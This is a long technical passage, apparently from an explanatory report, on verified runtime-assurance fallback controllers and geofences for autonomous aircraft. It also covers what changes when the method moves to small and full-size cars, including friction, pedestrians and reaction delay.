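and it has moved forward by the integral of v cos θ(t) and sideways by the integral of v sin θ(t). If j is zero, the heading changes at a steady rate and the path is a circle. If a₀ is zero too, the path is a straight line. Otherwise the path is an Euler spiral, a curve whose curvature increases or decreases steadily along its length. mechref, a reference site for mechanics, gives the example of a car on a track. Going directly from a straight into a circular bend changes the sideways acceleration suddenly, and a stretch of Euler spiral between them makes the change gradual.

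The t² inside the sine and cosine makes the proofs harder. The integrals have no formula in elementary functions, so computers approximate them using Fresnel integrals.

Rolling into the turn adds noticeably to the distance the jet needs. Suppose the jet takes 3 s to reach a 45-degree bank, with its sideways acceleration rising steadily. It covers about 1,260 ft during the roll while its heading changes by only 6.6 degrees, then needs another 4,900 ft to finish turning parallel to the fence. The total is about 6,160 ft, compared with 5,530 ft under the circular model, which assumes the turn starts instantly. A geofence using the circular model would therefore start the turn 630 ft too late.

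### Predicting a violation and choosing a turn

The safeable and critical states from the ACAS X controller suggest a rule for when such a geofence should act. The autonomy keeps control as long as some recovery turn, started at the next check, would still stay inside the fence. With one check per second, the watchdog must act between 6,580 and 6,160 ft from a fence directly ahead to guarantee that the jet in the example can make its turn.

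The choice of turn depends on the shape of the area. Suppose the jet is 7,000 ft from the fence ahead, 8,000 ft from the fence on its left and 20,000 ft from the one on its right. A left turn clears the fence ahead, but continuing the circle takes the jet about 11,000 ft to the left, well outside the area. Circling right keeps it inside indefinitely. A rule based only on the nearest fence would provide no basis for choosing between the two turns.

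Uncertainty makes the controller act earlier, as it did with the pilots. If the jet reaches a bank of only 40 degrees, its sideways acceleration drops by about a sixth, and it needs about 7,200 ft to turn parallel to the fence. A 30-knot tailwind adds more than 1,100 ft to the original turn, because the wind carries the aircraft towards the fence during the roughly 22 s it takes to turn parallel. An engineer has to decide how much of this uncertainty the bounds should cover, and every extra allowance leaves less space for the test.

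### What the team proved and what it flew

The APL team proved its theorems about the geofence in Coq. The theorems cover only keep-in boundaries, not the no-go zones in TACE. The proofs also take as an axiom that a straight line is the shortest path between two points. This is mathematically harmless, but Coq did not check it.

The team then implemented the algorithm, added extensions to handle nondeterminism, and flew it on an autonomous aircraft. The flight is good evidence that the method can run on a real aircraft, and it could also test whether the aircraft turned as the model assumed.

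It is less clear whether this was part of TACE, which Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) do not name in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*. They wrote that their approach "is being applied" in a larger effort funded by AFRL, in which their subtask was to create a verified watchdog for testing autonomous aircraft safely. They give the predictive geofence as an example.

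The effort was very probably TACE or a direct offshoot of it, but the evidence is circumstantial and the public sources do not confirm this. TACE was APL's system for this purpose, and its override component was already called the watchdog. By 2019 TACE was part of an AFRL programme, and an AFRL office also funded the geofence. The geofence team thanked Christopher Eaton and Reed Young for their leadership. Eaton had been chief engineer of the Edwards unit that flew TACE and by 2023 was APL's project manager for it, while Young coauthored the 2018 account of the system.

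The flight software is publicly described as an implementation with extensions, so it is unclear whether the code was verified. The team could have extracted the program from Coq, as APL did for parts of the ACAS X controller, or written it by hand without the protection that extraction gives. The evidence supports the claim that a verified algorithm flew, but not the stronger claim that the program was verified.

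APL's 2023 paper on the car says that the approach "has been demonstrated" for testing autonomous aircraft. The geofence flight justifies that claim. But a geofence does not move, so the results do not show that a fallback controller with proved collision predicates has kept two real aircraft apart. The Lynx aircraft at Edwards turned away from each other because of a simple distance threshold.

Proofs could also help with the logic that decides which response the watchdog uses. Lowman and Van Besien's example had one state for normal testing, others for each violation and each recovery, and a condition that determined when each state was active. In early simulations, the watchdog once had no active state, and the simulated aircraft drifted with nothing in control. They proposed using a solver to prove, for every new configuration, that at least one state is always active and that every safe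 state can be reached. Such a proof would not cover turn radius. A watchdog needs both kinds of proof, because even a correct prediction does not help if the logic fails to act on it.

The logic becomes harder when two constraints conflict. In one simulation, a hostile aircraft chased another to the edge of the range, and both repeatedly crossed the boundary as the responses to proximity and to the boundary alternated. The design addressed conflicts by recalculating the urgency of each violation about once a second. This sets priorities but does not guarantee that any manoeuvre satisfies both constraints.

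### NASA's verified algorithms

Balachandran, Narkawicz and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center worked on the same problem in *A Geofence Violation Prevention Mechanism for Small UAS*. They limit how fast a small drone may approach a fence, allowing for uncertainty in its state, and proved several of their formulas in PVS. In its simplest form, such a limit is the rule for the car and the wall. A drone that can brake at 8 ft/s² may approach a fence 100 ft away at no more than 40 ft/s, or about 24 knots. This kind of limit suits a drone that can hover, while the APL model is closer to what a fixed-wing aircraft needs.

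ICAROUS, NASA's open-source software for small uncrewed aircraft, combines verified algorithms for geofences and for avoiding other traffic. Like the TACE watchdog, it can run on a companion computer next to the autopilot. The two differ mainly in purpose. TACE protects a test range from the autonomy under test and then waits for the test director. NASA designed ICAROUS to help a drone complete its mission without constant supervision, so it has to find a way around an obstacle and back to the route.

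TACE sends its recovery commands through the vendor's autopilot, so an autopilot failure could prevent a recovery even if the watchdog made the right decision. Ancel (2024) describes a more recent NASA architecture for flights over cities, in which the safety functions run independently of an unassured autopilot. The architecture estimates risk during the flight and carries out a contingency either automatically or through a pilot.

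A verified algorithm can still be coded incorrectly. Munoz (2016) raised this problem in a set of NASA slides, asking of the verified algorithms, "but is the code correct?" One way NASA checks is to write the program by hand, run it and the formal specification on the same difficult test cases, and compare the numerical results. This can expose rounding errors and coding mistakes, but only in the chosen test cases.

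Plaidypvs is a newer NASA tool that adds differential dynamic logic, in which the ACAS X climb theorems are stated, to PVS. Researchers can write the same kind of hybrid program as in KeYmaera X and use PVS's existing mathematical libraries in the proof, including those for functions such as sine and cosine. Like APL's Coq libraries, Plaidypvs is a tool for writing proofs, whereas TACE is a watchdog.

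### What aviation standards ask for

The main standard for runtime assurance in aviation is ASTM F3269-21, from ASTM International. It describes an architecture very similar to simplex, in which a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions surround a complex function that developers don't have to assure to the full level. Developers have to define the limits the monitor enforces and show that it can detect a problem early enough for the recovery to work. For the jet, they have to account for sensor delay, the time between checks and the time the jet takes to roll into the turn.

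TACE has all of these parts, but that does not make it compliant. The standard moves the burden of evidence from the autonomy to the monitor and everything the monitor needs, including its computer, operating system and sensors. Two Raspberry Pi boards are reasonable for a small aircraft over a controlled range, but flying over people would require much stronger evidence about the hardware.

The standard doesn't require a machine-checked proof either. RTCA's rules for airborne software, DO-178C, have a formal methods supplement, DO-333, that lets developers use proofs as evidence for some verification objectives. The proof has to match the requirements, and the developers have to justify its assumptions. They still have to test the finished program on the computer that will fly. So the geofence theorem could replace some testing of the prediction algorithm, but not the measurements of how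 fast the aircraft rolls.

Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) argue that the cost, time and uncertainty of verification should help determine which safety measure a designer chooses. A simple fence with a large buffer is easy to verify but wastes airspace. A predictive fence recovers most of that space but needs a more complicated argument. The extra effort is likely to be worthwhile for a fast jet and much less so for a 30-knot drone.

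Industry has started to build products around the standard. Logan (2025) describes a project at Shield AI, a defence company, to develop a runtime assurance system for its autonomy software. The system has several monitors and is designed to comply with F3269-21. Its designers have to decide which monitor takes priority when they conflict, the same problem that sent Lowman and Van Besien's simulated aircraft back and forth across the fence.

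## What happened when the aircraft method was put on a small car?

In 2023 the APL team and roboticists from Johns Hopkins University's engineering school reported putting a fallback controller based on the aircraft design on a one-fifth-scale car. *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance* (Genin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that drives among pedestrians and other vehicles, and the fallback controller that overrides it when a collision threatens. The researchers tested the two together in simulation and on the car.

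The work came out of VALUES, a project that received seed funding from the university's Institute for Assured Autonomy in 2020–2022 (LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues, 2021, *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy*). Its leaders were Greg Hager and Marin Kobilarov of the engineering school and Aurora Schmidt of APL, a coauthor of the ACAS X proofs. They wanted to combine physics-based models, neural networks that keep learning, and formal proofs.

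### A planner that minimises one number

The primary controller simulates a short stretch of driving for each option and picks the one with the lowest cost, a single number that adds up terms for jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), progress towards the goal, distance to obstacles and other factors. Genin and colleagues point out that because a planner like this trades safety against performance, it sometimes leaves a much smaller safety margin and may then collide if its sensors are noisy.

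An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the planner chooses how widely to pass a pedestrian by minimising a penalty. A clearance of d metres adds wd points for lost progress and comfort and 1/d points for being close. The total, wd + 1/d, is lowest at d = 1/√w. With w = 1, the car passes 1 m away. If an engineer raises w to 4 because the car is too timid, it passes 0.5 m away, although nobody decided that half a metre was enough. If the sensors then overestimate the pedestrian's distance by 0.6 m, the car hits the pedestrian.

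A steeper penalty for closeness would push the car outwards, but the planner could still trade some of that distance for progress. Making the penalty infinite below 1 m would turn it into a hard constraint instead of one term in a sum, and it would still apply only to the part of the future that the planner simulates. A car travelling at 5 m/s with brakes that provide 2 m/s² needs 6.25 m to stop. If its planner looks 1 s ahead, an obstacle 5.5 m away is beyond the simulated stretch, and carrying on may have the lowest total penalty even though the car is already too close to stop.

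*Robust Policy Search for an Agile Ground Vehicle Under Perception Uncertainty* (Sefati, Mishra and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study with four of the same authors, used a one-fifth-scale car built from a modified hobby vehicle, very probably the same one. Its cost function adds squared acceleration, squared distance from the centre of the track, the error in speed, a penalty for obstacles that grows with speed, and a penalty for driving where a pedestrian is likely to go. The researchers trained two driving policies in simulation. One swerved around a pedestrian by a fixed amount, and the other swerved further when the pedestrian's sensed position was less certain.

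Over 100 simulated test runs, the fixed policy stayed an average of 0.71 m from the edge of the region where the pedestrian probably was, and entered that region in 5 runs. The adaptive policy stayed 2.01 m away on average and never entered it, so a better cost function can make a planner much safer without any fallback. But in a lap with perfect sensing, the adaptive policy passed within 0.65 m of a pedestrian, compared with 0.93 m for the fixed policy. This was appropriate given the sensor data, but the adaptive policy's margin depends on accurate estimates of sensor uncertainty, and a detector that was confident but wrong would make it drive closer.

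### When the fallback takes over

Genin and colleagues kept the aircraft controller's rule for intervening, so the fallback leaves the planner alone until the car reaches a critical state.

The formula for the car and the wall gives an idea of the distances involved. Take a model car travelling at 4 m/s that can brake at 4 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², and whose fallback checks the distance every tenth of a second. A person ahead may walk towards it at up to 1.5 m/s. If the car brakes now, it stops in 1 s and 2 m, and the person covers up to 1.5 m in that time, so the car needs 3.5 m. If the planner keeps control for one more interval and accelerates, the car needs about 4.3 m. The fallback therefore does nothing beyond 4.3 m and brakes between 4.3 and 3.5 m. Below 3.5 m, braking may not be enough, and the car needs another manoeuvre that has been proved safe.

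Someone standing beside the car's path is harder to deal with. A person 0.5 m from the path can step into it in a third of a second, while the car needs a second to stop from 4 m/s. To be sure of stopping in time, the car would have to pass at no more than about 1.3 m/s, roughly walking pace. A planner that routinely passes people half a metre away at 4 m/s would repeatedly trigger a fallback that allows for this step. Kouskoulas and colleagues warned in 2021 that the two controllers may interfere with each other so that the vehicle makes little progress towards its goal. In their abstract, Genin and colleagues report fewer collisions but not how much the fallback slowed the car.

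They also argue that the design suits systems that keep learning, because the fallback maintains safety even when the primary controller changes. The aircraft argument supports this, as long as the new planner cannot command anything outside the limits the fallback assumes. But the planner in this study greedily minimised a cost function, so the claim about continual learning rests on the architecture and was not demonstrated.

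### What could stay and what had to change

The APL team had always intended the method for more than aircraft. A 2019 project that extended the fallback design was called "A ModelPlex Approach to a Verified Robotics Code Kit". The division between primary and fallback controllers, the critical states and the use of nondeterminism all apply to a car unchanged. Genin and colleagues allow for uncertainty in how the car responds and how the obstacles move.

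The ACAS X proofs themselves are much less useful on the ground because they rely on vertical separation, which a car doesn't have. A car's controller has to ensure that the car never gets too close horizontally.

APL's proofs about the arrival times of turning aircraft are closer to what a car needs, and Genin and colleagues cite the 2020 version. If the car passes a point between 1 and 1.5 s from now and a pedestrian can't get there in under 2 s, the two can't collide at that point. A car controller would need this to hold for every point where their paths could cross.

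A car also turns differently from an aircraft, whose turning radius depends on its speed and bank angle. Sefati and colleagues use the bicycle model, a standard simplification that merges the left and right wheels, in which the radius is the wheelbase divided by the tangent of the steering angle. With a wheelbase of 0.5 m and the wheels turned 20 degrees, the radius is about 1.4 m. At 4 m/s, however, that turn would need a sideways acceleration of 11.7 m/s², more than gravity. If the tyres can provide only 6 m/s², the tightest possible radius at that speed is about 2.7 m. Bounds on a car's turns therefore depend on grip, and engineers have to choose them for the most slippery surface the car will meet.

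The steering angle also does not change instantly. In the model that Sefati and colleagues use, the controller sets how fast the angle changes, so the car enters a bend gradually, much as the jet rolled into its bank. The Euler spirals in APL's geofence may fit this gradual turn better than circular arcs.

The car also needs a new library of manoeuvres, because none of the seven ACAS X plans applies to it. Unlike a fixed-wing aircraft in flight, a car can stop, so the open-ended last action of a plan can be to brake and remain stationary. This makes the proof simpler, at least if no other vehicle drives into the stopped car.

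The obstacles are less predictable. Sefati and colleagues predict each pedestrian's destination from their movements and give every possible goal a probability. A planner can use such a prediction, but a proof can use it only if the pedestrian is certain to behave as predicted. The safe alternative is to assume a maximum walking speed and allow any direction. After 2 s, a person who can walk at 1.5 m/s may be anywhere in a circle 6 m across. One such circle would cover most of the width of the 18 m by 10 m oval track where Sefati and colleagues tested their car. Narrower bounds give the car more room, but the guarantee fails if the pedestrian does something unusual.

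The remaining change concerns how the car estimates where everything is. Genin and colleagues cite a standard robotics package that estimates a vehicle's position and speed with an extended Kalman filter, which combines sensor readings with a model of the motion. Such filters describe the error in their estimates by a bell curve, which sets no limit on the error, but a proof needs a limit. If engineers set it at three standard deviations, about 1 estimate in 370 will fall outside it in any given direction. At ten estimates a second, that is one every 37 s on average, although in practice the errors would come in bunches. A wider limit makes violations rarer but causes the fallback to brake earlier.

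The fallback can also fail when the planner does. If both rely on the same detector and it misses a pedestrian, neither will react. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that the classic arrangement, with a separate safety controller, is unlikely to meet every demand on a runtime monitor for autonomous vehicles. It proposes that the main controller instead supply a certificate with its decisions, which a monitor then checks. The team tried this on obstacle detection with laser sensors, using a race car.

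### "Excludes" and "significantly reduces"

Genin and colleagues write in their abstract that the fallback "excludes the possibility of collisions", but also that it "significantly reduces the number of collisions" in stressing simulation scenarios. The second claim suggests that some collisions still occurred, which contradicts the first.

The two statements are compatible only if the exclusion applies to the mathematical model, in which the car and everyone around it stay within the assumed bounds, and the reduction applies to simulations, which need not respect those bounds. The wording suggests that some collisions remained in the simulations. When the aircraft controller prevented every NMAC in simulations with accurate sensors, Kouskoulas and colleagues wrote that it had "eliminated" them, and Genin and colleagues would presumably have used a similar word if their controller had prevented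 every collision.

Sensor noise is the most likely cause of any remaining collisions. Genin and colleagues say the planner crashed because its margins were too thin to allow for noise, and noise also caused the aircraft controller to fail in its hardest simulated encounters. Some scenarios may also have begun too late for any manoeuvre to work, as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car. No controller can rule out every collision, because a pedestrian who may walk anywhere may walk into a stopped car. A theorem that excludes all collisions must therefore either restrict what pedestrians do or not count this kind.

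"Excludes" is therefore too strong unless the reader supplies the condition. "Significantly reduces" is more useful, and it is credible because the aircraft results followed the same pattern. The practical benefit is hard to judge, though, because the abstract doesn't give the size of the reduction and the scenarios were meant to be difficult. In the aircraft study, a large improvement in selected encounters shrank to a small and uncertain one in ordinary traffic. A comparable estimate for a car would require a model of ordinary driving and a count of how often the fallback braked unnecessarily.

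### Tests on the real car

Genin and colleagues say in their abstract that the reduction in collisions was found in simulations, but in their introduction they cite both simulations and vehicle tests. Most of the evidence probably comes from the simulations, because collisions on a test track are rare and a handful of laps can't show that they have become rarer.

In the earlier study, Sefati and colleagues tested both of their policies on the real car. Each completed ten successful runs around the track with pedestrians present, so the success rate didn't show the difference that had been obvious in simulation. The sensing was also unusually good. The detector's estimate of its own error was typically a few centimetres or less, which the team called near perfect, so they added artificial uncertainty of 1 to 2 m to see how the policies would cope. The track tests were still useful evidence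 that software trained in simulation could drive a physical car.

Collision avoidance is harder for a one-fifth-scale car than for a full-size one in some ways and easier in others. Timing and pedestrian speed make it harder. If a full-size car travels at 30 mph (13.4 m/s), a small car with the same braking deceleration must travel at 6 m/s to stop in a fifth of the distance. Everything then happens 2.2 times as fast, so a 0.1 s delay in the small car's software matters as much as a 0.22 s delay in the large one's. Pedestrians are not scaled down, so a person walking at 1.4 m/s near the small car corresponds to one running at 3.1 m/s near the large one.

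In other respects, a small car is a much easier test than a full-size one. A one-fifth-scale car has about 1/125 of the mass and, at its lower speed, about 1/625 of the crash energy, so researchers can drive it around people. Its grip, braking and steering response also differ from those of a full-size car, so engineers would have to measure all the bounds again for a full-size car.

### Has anyone tried it on a full-size car?

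No test of this controller on a full-size vehicle appears to have been published. LaPointe and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the institute expected to hold demonstrations in several areas, including autonomous vehicles, but the seed funding for VALUES covered only 2020–2022. Kouskoulas, the lead author of many of the APL proofs, had also left the laboratory for a software company. Either may explain why the work stopped at one-fifth scale, though nobody involved seems to have given a reason.

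Another group had already put a verified supervisor on a larger experimental vehicle. In *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor*, Krook, Svensson and colleagues (2019) used model checking, which searches every state of a finite model, to verify the logic that switches an automated vehicle from its normal planners to a safe stop. Their proof shows that the vehicle changes modes correctly, but not that a braking car will stop before it reaches a pedestrian, which is the purpose of APL's collision predicates.

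## Which assumptions about motion and traffic fail on the road?

Putting the controller on a full-size car would take more than new measurements of braking and steering, because most of the aircraft proofs' assumptions fail in traffic. The proofs assume one intruder, an escape by climbing or descending, a separation of hundreds of feet, an acceleration that any complying pilot can achieve, and a new decision about once a second. Collision avoidance is easier on the ground in one respect, because a car can stop.

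### Many road users at once

APL's test checks one pair at a time, so twenty road users need only twenty times as much arithmetic as one. But a car may be able to avoid each road user separately and still have no single manoeuvre that avoids them all. Suppose a child runs out in front of a car while a lorry follows close behind and an oncoming car fills the other lane. Braking avoids the child and keeping speed avoids the lorry, but the car can't do both. Three aircraft could face the same problem, but they rarely meet and usually have room to climb or descend.

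Considering every possible response, instead of a short library of plans, soon takes too much computing power. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2019) describes a controller that does this for a full-size car and one other vehicle. It uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from a collision, much as the ACAS X calculation does. For each state, it stores the smallest gap that the worst possible driver of the other car could force. Seven numbers describe the two cars, the grid has about 10 million points, and the calculation took 70 hours. A third car would add four numbers and make the grid nearly 14,000 times larger. If the computing time grew in proportion, it would be about a century.

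Many proofs about road vehicles don't model crowded traffic. For example, the verified car-following program in *Synchronous Programming with Refinement Types* (2024) includes only one other vehicle, directly ahead, and the controlled car can only change its acceleration.

Other road users may also be more agile than the car. Cleaveland and colleagues point out that no proof is possible against an intruder that is strictly more manoeuvrable than the vehicle being controlled. Leung and colleagues assumed that the other car had the same limits on power, steering and grip as their own. Some motorcycles exceed those limits, and a pedestrian can reverse direction in a step. A car can't reliably dodge a pedestrian, so any guarantee of avoiding one has to rely on stopping.

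### Escaping in the same plane as the traffic

In the aircraft proofs, a climb doesn't change when the aircraft could meet, so a computer can find those time windows once and test every plan against them. On a road, braking changes when the car arrives and steering changes where it goes, so the windows are different for every plan.

A car can still steer around an obstacle when it is too late to brake. If the tyres can provide 7 m/s² of acceleration, a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 16 m to stop. Ignoring the time it takes to turn the wheels, the same car can move 2 m sideways in 0.76 s, or 11 m of road. At 30 m/s, it needs 64 m to stop and 23 m to move 2 m sideways. But after those 2 m the car is still moving sideways at about 5 m/s. It needs another 2 m to stop that sideways motion, which puts it 4 m to the side of its original path and in the next lane. A plan to swerve therefore has to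 include a proof that the next lane is clear.

A car's tyres share their grip between braking and turning. If they can provide at most 7 m/s² of acceleration and the car brakes at 5 m/s², only √(7² − 5²), or 4.9 m/s², remains for turning. In *PCARNN–DCBF*, a study of virtual fences for road vehicles, Yu and Scheidegger (2025) recommend braking when the car can stop within the space it has or when the space beside it is scarce or uncertain. They prefer steering when there is enough room at the side and the car would remain stable.

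Leung and colleagues found that when a person steered another car carelessly towards theirs, their controller sometimes swerved smoothly out of the way and completely off the road. Adding a wall as a second worst-case calculation kept the car on the road, but the car braked hard almost to a halt and then steered at full lock. The wall calculation had no effect until the last possible moment because it assumed that the car could always take extreme action then. A planner that looked ahead and treated the wall as a fixed limit steered the car back smoothly.

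### Half a metre instead of 500 feet

The required separation is a parameter in the aircraft predicate, so the algebra would still hold if an engineer replaced 500 ft with half a metre. But the separation must also be large enough to cover errors from everything the model leaves out. A 10 ft error in an aircraft's position is 2% of the radius of the NMAC drum, while the same error on a road is wider than a car.

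In Leung and colleagues' experiments, the controller stepped in when the worst-case gap fell below a 5 cm buffer. They concluded that a buffer over about half a metre would prevent two cars from swapping lanes, even if the other driver was careful. Even with the 5 cm buffer, the other car could make theirs swerve by staying in its own lane slightly off centre.

The shape of the vehicle matters too. The drum around an aircraft is round, so the aircraft's heading doesn't affect it, but a car is a rectangle that rotates as it turns. Its front can move aside faster than its rear, so when two cars travel side by side, the unsafe region around one is shaped like a pear. A simpler model can hide errors as large as the whole margin. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) tested a controller that keeps a car between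 two track edges, and measured the distance from the car's centre of gravity. A car 1.9 m wide could have almost a metre of its body over the edge before this counted as a violation.

### One check a second

ACAS X updates its advice once a second, which is too slow for a car. By the formula for the car and the wall, a car at 15 m/s that can brake at 4 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s² needs 52 m of clear road if its controller checks once a second. It needs 30 m with ten checks a second and just over 28 m with a hundred, which is almost the braking distance alone.

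Mechanical delay can break a controller's guarantee even when its computation is fast. Leung and colleagues' controller ran 100 times a second, yet the stored worst-case gap fell from about half a metre to minus 0.3 m within a few tenths of a second. A negative value means that a perfectly hostile driver could force a collision. The calculation had assumed that the car could change its steering angle instantly, but the real steering took about 2 s to turn from lock to lock. The guarantee therefore failed briefly, although the car avoided the collision.

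Sahin and colleagues model this delay by limiting how fast the steering angle and the driving or braking force can change. The braking force then takes about 1.1 s to build from zero to its maximum, which adds as much stopping distance as half a second of doing nothing, even if the decision to brake is instant.

### A pedestrian on the pavement

A full-size car travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) that needs 1 s to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² covers 15 m before the brakes act and 28 m afterwards, so it stops in about 43 m and 4.75 s. A pedestrian hurrying at 2 m/s can cover 9.5 m in that time. If the controller's only safe plan is to brake, and it must allow for anything the pedestrian might do, it has to start braking 43 m before it reaches anyone within 9.5 m of its path, which on most streets includes everyone on the pavement.

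Adding "keep going" to the library helps a little. The car would pass a person 43 m ahead in a little over 3 s, during which they could cover about 6 m, so it need not brake for a lone person more than about 6 m from its path. But if people are standing all along the pavement, there is always someone further ahead, so the car cannot rely on continuing and must be slow enough to stop before any of them could reach it. The last column of the table gives that speed for people 5 m from the car's path.

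| Surface and braking | Stopping distance | Stopping time | Distance the pedestrian covers | Highest safe speed past people 5 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, 7 m/s² | 31 m | 3.1 s | 6.3 m | 10.5 m/s |
| Cautious figure, 4 m/s² | 43 m | 4.75 s | 9.5 m | 6 m/s |
| Ice, 1 m/s² | 128 m | 16 s | 32 m | 1.5 m/s |

If people are within 2 m, no speed is safe, because they can step in front of the car before its brakes act. If the delay were cut to 0.2 s, the car could pass people 3 m away at about 9 m/s on a dry road, but on ice it would still be limited to 1.3 m/s, which is slower than a walk.

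Human drivers routinely pass people at the kerb at 15 m/s because they expect them to stay there. A proof based on the same assumption doesn't cover a person who steps out. Another option is a set of rules that assign blame, such as those Strauss and Mitsch (2023) formalised in *Slow Down, Move Over*. Both approaches also assume that the car can see everyone on the pavement, but parked vehicles often block its view.

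### How much grip does the road have?

The aircraft proofs expect a pilot to accelerate at g/4, far below what the aircraft can do, but a car in an emergency needs nearly all the force its tyres can exert. That force is limited by the friction coefficient μ, the largest force a tyre can exert divided by the weight on it. On a level road a car can brake at no more than about μ times g, so the rows of the table correspond to μ of about 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1.

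A single friction bound low enough for ice would make the car keep 128 m clear on a dry town street, so the bound has to change with the road surface. Errors in the bound matter most where grip is poor. A car at 15 m/s that overestimates the friction coefficient by 0.1 needs 1.5 m more than expected to brake if the true value is 0.82, and 19 m more if it is 0.2.

No sensor measures friction directly. *Discovering the Kalman-Bucy-Koopman Filter* (2026) explains that a car has to infer it from motion such as sideways acceleration and yaw rate (how fast the car is rotating), and that the estimate works only with enough steering. A car cruising straight ahead behaves almost identically on dry asphalt and on ice. Braking gives a lower bound on friction. Decelerating at 4 m/s² shows that the friction coefficient is at least 0.4 at that spot, while gentle braking at 1 m/s² shows only that it is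 at least 0.1.

The friction estimate also describes the road under the car, not the road ahead. In a simulated highway test in *Policy Library CBF* (2026), the friction value changed only after the car entered the new stretch of road. Suppose the car in the table uses the dry-road figure and reacts exactly 31 m from an obstacle, but the last 10 m are ice. It loses some speed on the dry part, almost none on the ice, and hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s.

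The simplest vehicle models also fail on slippery roads. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) notes that tyre forces may saturate on wet or icy roads, so that turning the wheel further gives no more turning force, and that braking and steering then affect each other. Yu and Scheidegger say the bicycle model used on the one-fifth-scale car is accurate in ordinary driving but leaves out effects, such as the shift of weight between wheels, that become important near the car's limits. Emergency manoeuvres are likely to take place near those limits.

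### Estimating the car's behaviour while driving

Several research groups have responded in 2025 and 2026 with safety filters whose vehicle model is learned from data or updated during the drive. A safety filter corrects the planner's command instead of replacing it. It keeps a margin, a function of the car's state called a control barrier function, and picks the command nearest to the planner's that does not let the margin shrink too fast.

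Sahin and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the worst-case margin for a car on a track, with friction as one of the inputs. One network can therefore cover any friction from 0.4 to 2.0, a range that excludes ice. In simulation, they tested the filter with nine true friction values and nine assumed ones, running each combination 30 times. The car stayed on the track in every run when the assumed value was correct or off by about 0.1. With a true friction of 0.92, an error of 0.2 in either direction sent the car off the track in about 40% of runs, and an error of 0.3 did so in about 90%.

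A controller can fail by assuming either too much grip or too little. At a true friction of 0.72, assuming 0.92 led to failure in 73% of runs, and assuming 0.52 led to failure in 17%. The failures from assuming too little grip are harder to handle in a proof. For the car and the wall, underestimating the brakes was always safe, so a lower bound was enough. A car that also has to steer needs an upper bound as well, because a correction meant for a slippery road can push a car with better grip off the track. Sahin and colleagues required a safe margin for every friction value in a band of 10% either side. This prevented every violation but lowered average speed by 8% when the true friction was 0.6.

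They then put the filter on a full-size electric car and asked a professional driver to steer it out of a marked corridor. The driver failed in every session, even at accelerations close to 1 g. But the surface was always dry, there was no other traffic, and the wrong friction values they tried on the car lay between 0.80 and 1.00, within the range where the simulation had shown no failures. The team describes the learned margin as uncertified, and the runs with correct friction support it only statistically. With no failures in 270 simulated runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level, and that bound is higher for any single friction value.

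*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the car's model instead of requiring a known friction value. It holds thousands of candidate models with different tyre properties. At each step, every candidate predicts where the car should be now, given its last state and command. The system sums each candidate's errors over the last few steps, keeps those that fit best, and requires the command to be safe under all the models it kept. On an F1TENTH car, a small autonomous racer, it compared 10,000 models 25 times a second. The car completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber ones, while the same controller with one fixed model crashed on both.

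A theorem guarantees that this method's command is safe if at least one retained model is as pessimistic as the real car or more so, and if some command satisfies all the retained models at once. AL-Sunni and colleagues can't check the first condition because there is no way to tell during a drive which candidate is pessimistic enough. They set the tolerance for retaining models by experiment, and on the hardware they set it to zero, so the filter used only the best-fitting model. The theorem then holds only if that model is pessimistic enough, which nothing guarantees. The second condition can also fail. When no command satisfied every constraint in their simulations of a small drone, the software passed on the planner's original command.

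A larger tolerance would make the guarantee more credible, but the filter would again have to treat the road as icy during gentle driving, because candidates with friction coefficients of 0.2 and 0.9 would predict nearly the same motion and it would have to keep both. Online estimation lets the filter relax this assumption only after the car has used enough grip to rule out the lower value.

Yu and Scheidegger learn a correction to the bicycle model from driving data, and keep the equations in a form that lets a solver find the nearest safe command quickly. They tested this only in simulation. When the solver can't meet the safety condition, it may break that condition at a high penalty, so strict safety holds only while the violation is zero. Leung and colleagues softened their constraint in the same way.

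An older remedy is to make the model deliberately conservative. The filter in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) uses a tyre model with reduced grip, which leaves some reserve but does not bound the error. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the safety calculation simple and updates one number, the maximum deceleration, as conditions change. This suits APL's predicates better than a learned margin does, because they already take acceleration bounds as inputs. A proof that holds for every value of the bound does not have to be repeated when the bound changes, but the correctness of the current estimate remains unproved.

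### When stopping is safe, and when it isn't

Since a car's plan can end at rest, a computer only needs to check the few seconds until the car stops. Yu and Scheidegger use such a check as a baseline for their fence. It simulates full braking in steps of 0.1 s for up to 5 s and intervenes if the car would cross the boundary by more than half a metre. They note that such checks are known to cause needless stops. Five seconds is also too short on ice, where a car braking from 15 m/s would still be moving at 10 m/s after that time.

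*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two versions of safety. Passive safety means that the robot never collides while it is moving. Passive friendly safety also requires it to leave other moving things enough room to avoid it. A car that stops abruptly in a fast lane satisfies passive safety even if a lorry then hits it.

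Suppose two cars are driving at 20 m/s with a 20 m gap. The front car brakes at 7 m/s², and the driver behind takes 1.5 s to respond and then brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first about 2.7 s after the first starts braking, with a speed difference of roughly 10 m/s. If the front car brakes at 4 m/s² instead and the rear car still brakes at 7 m/s², they don't collide, but the front car needs 50 m to stop instead of 29 m. A fallback that protects both cars would have to start braking earlier, which may be impossible when a child has just run into the road.

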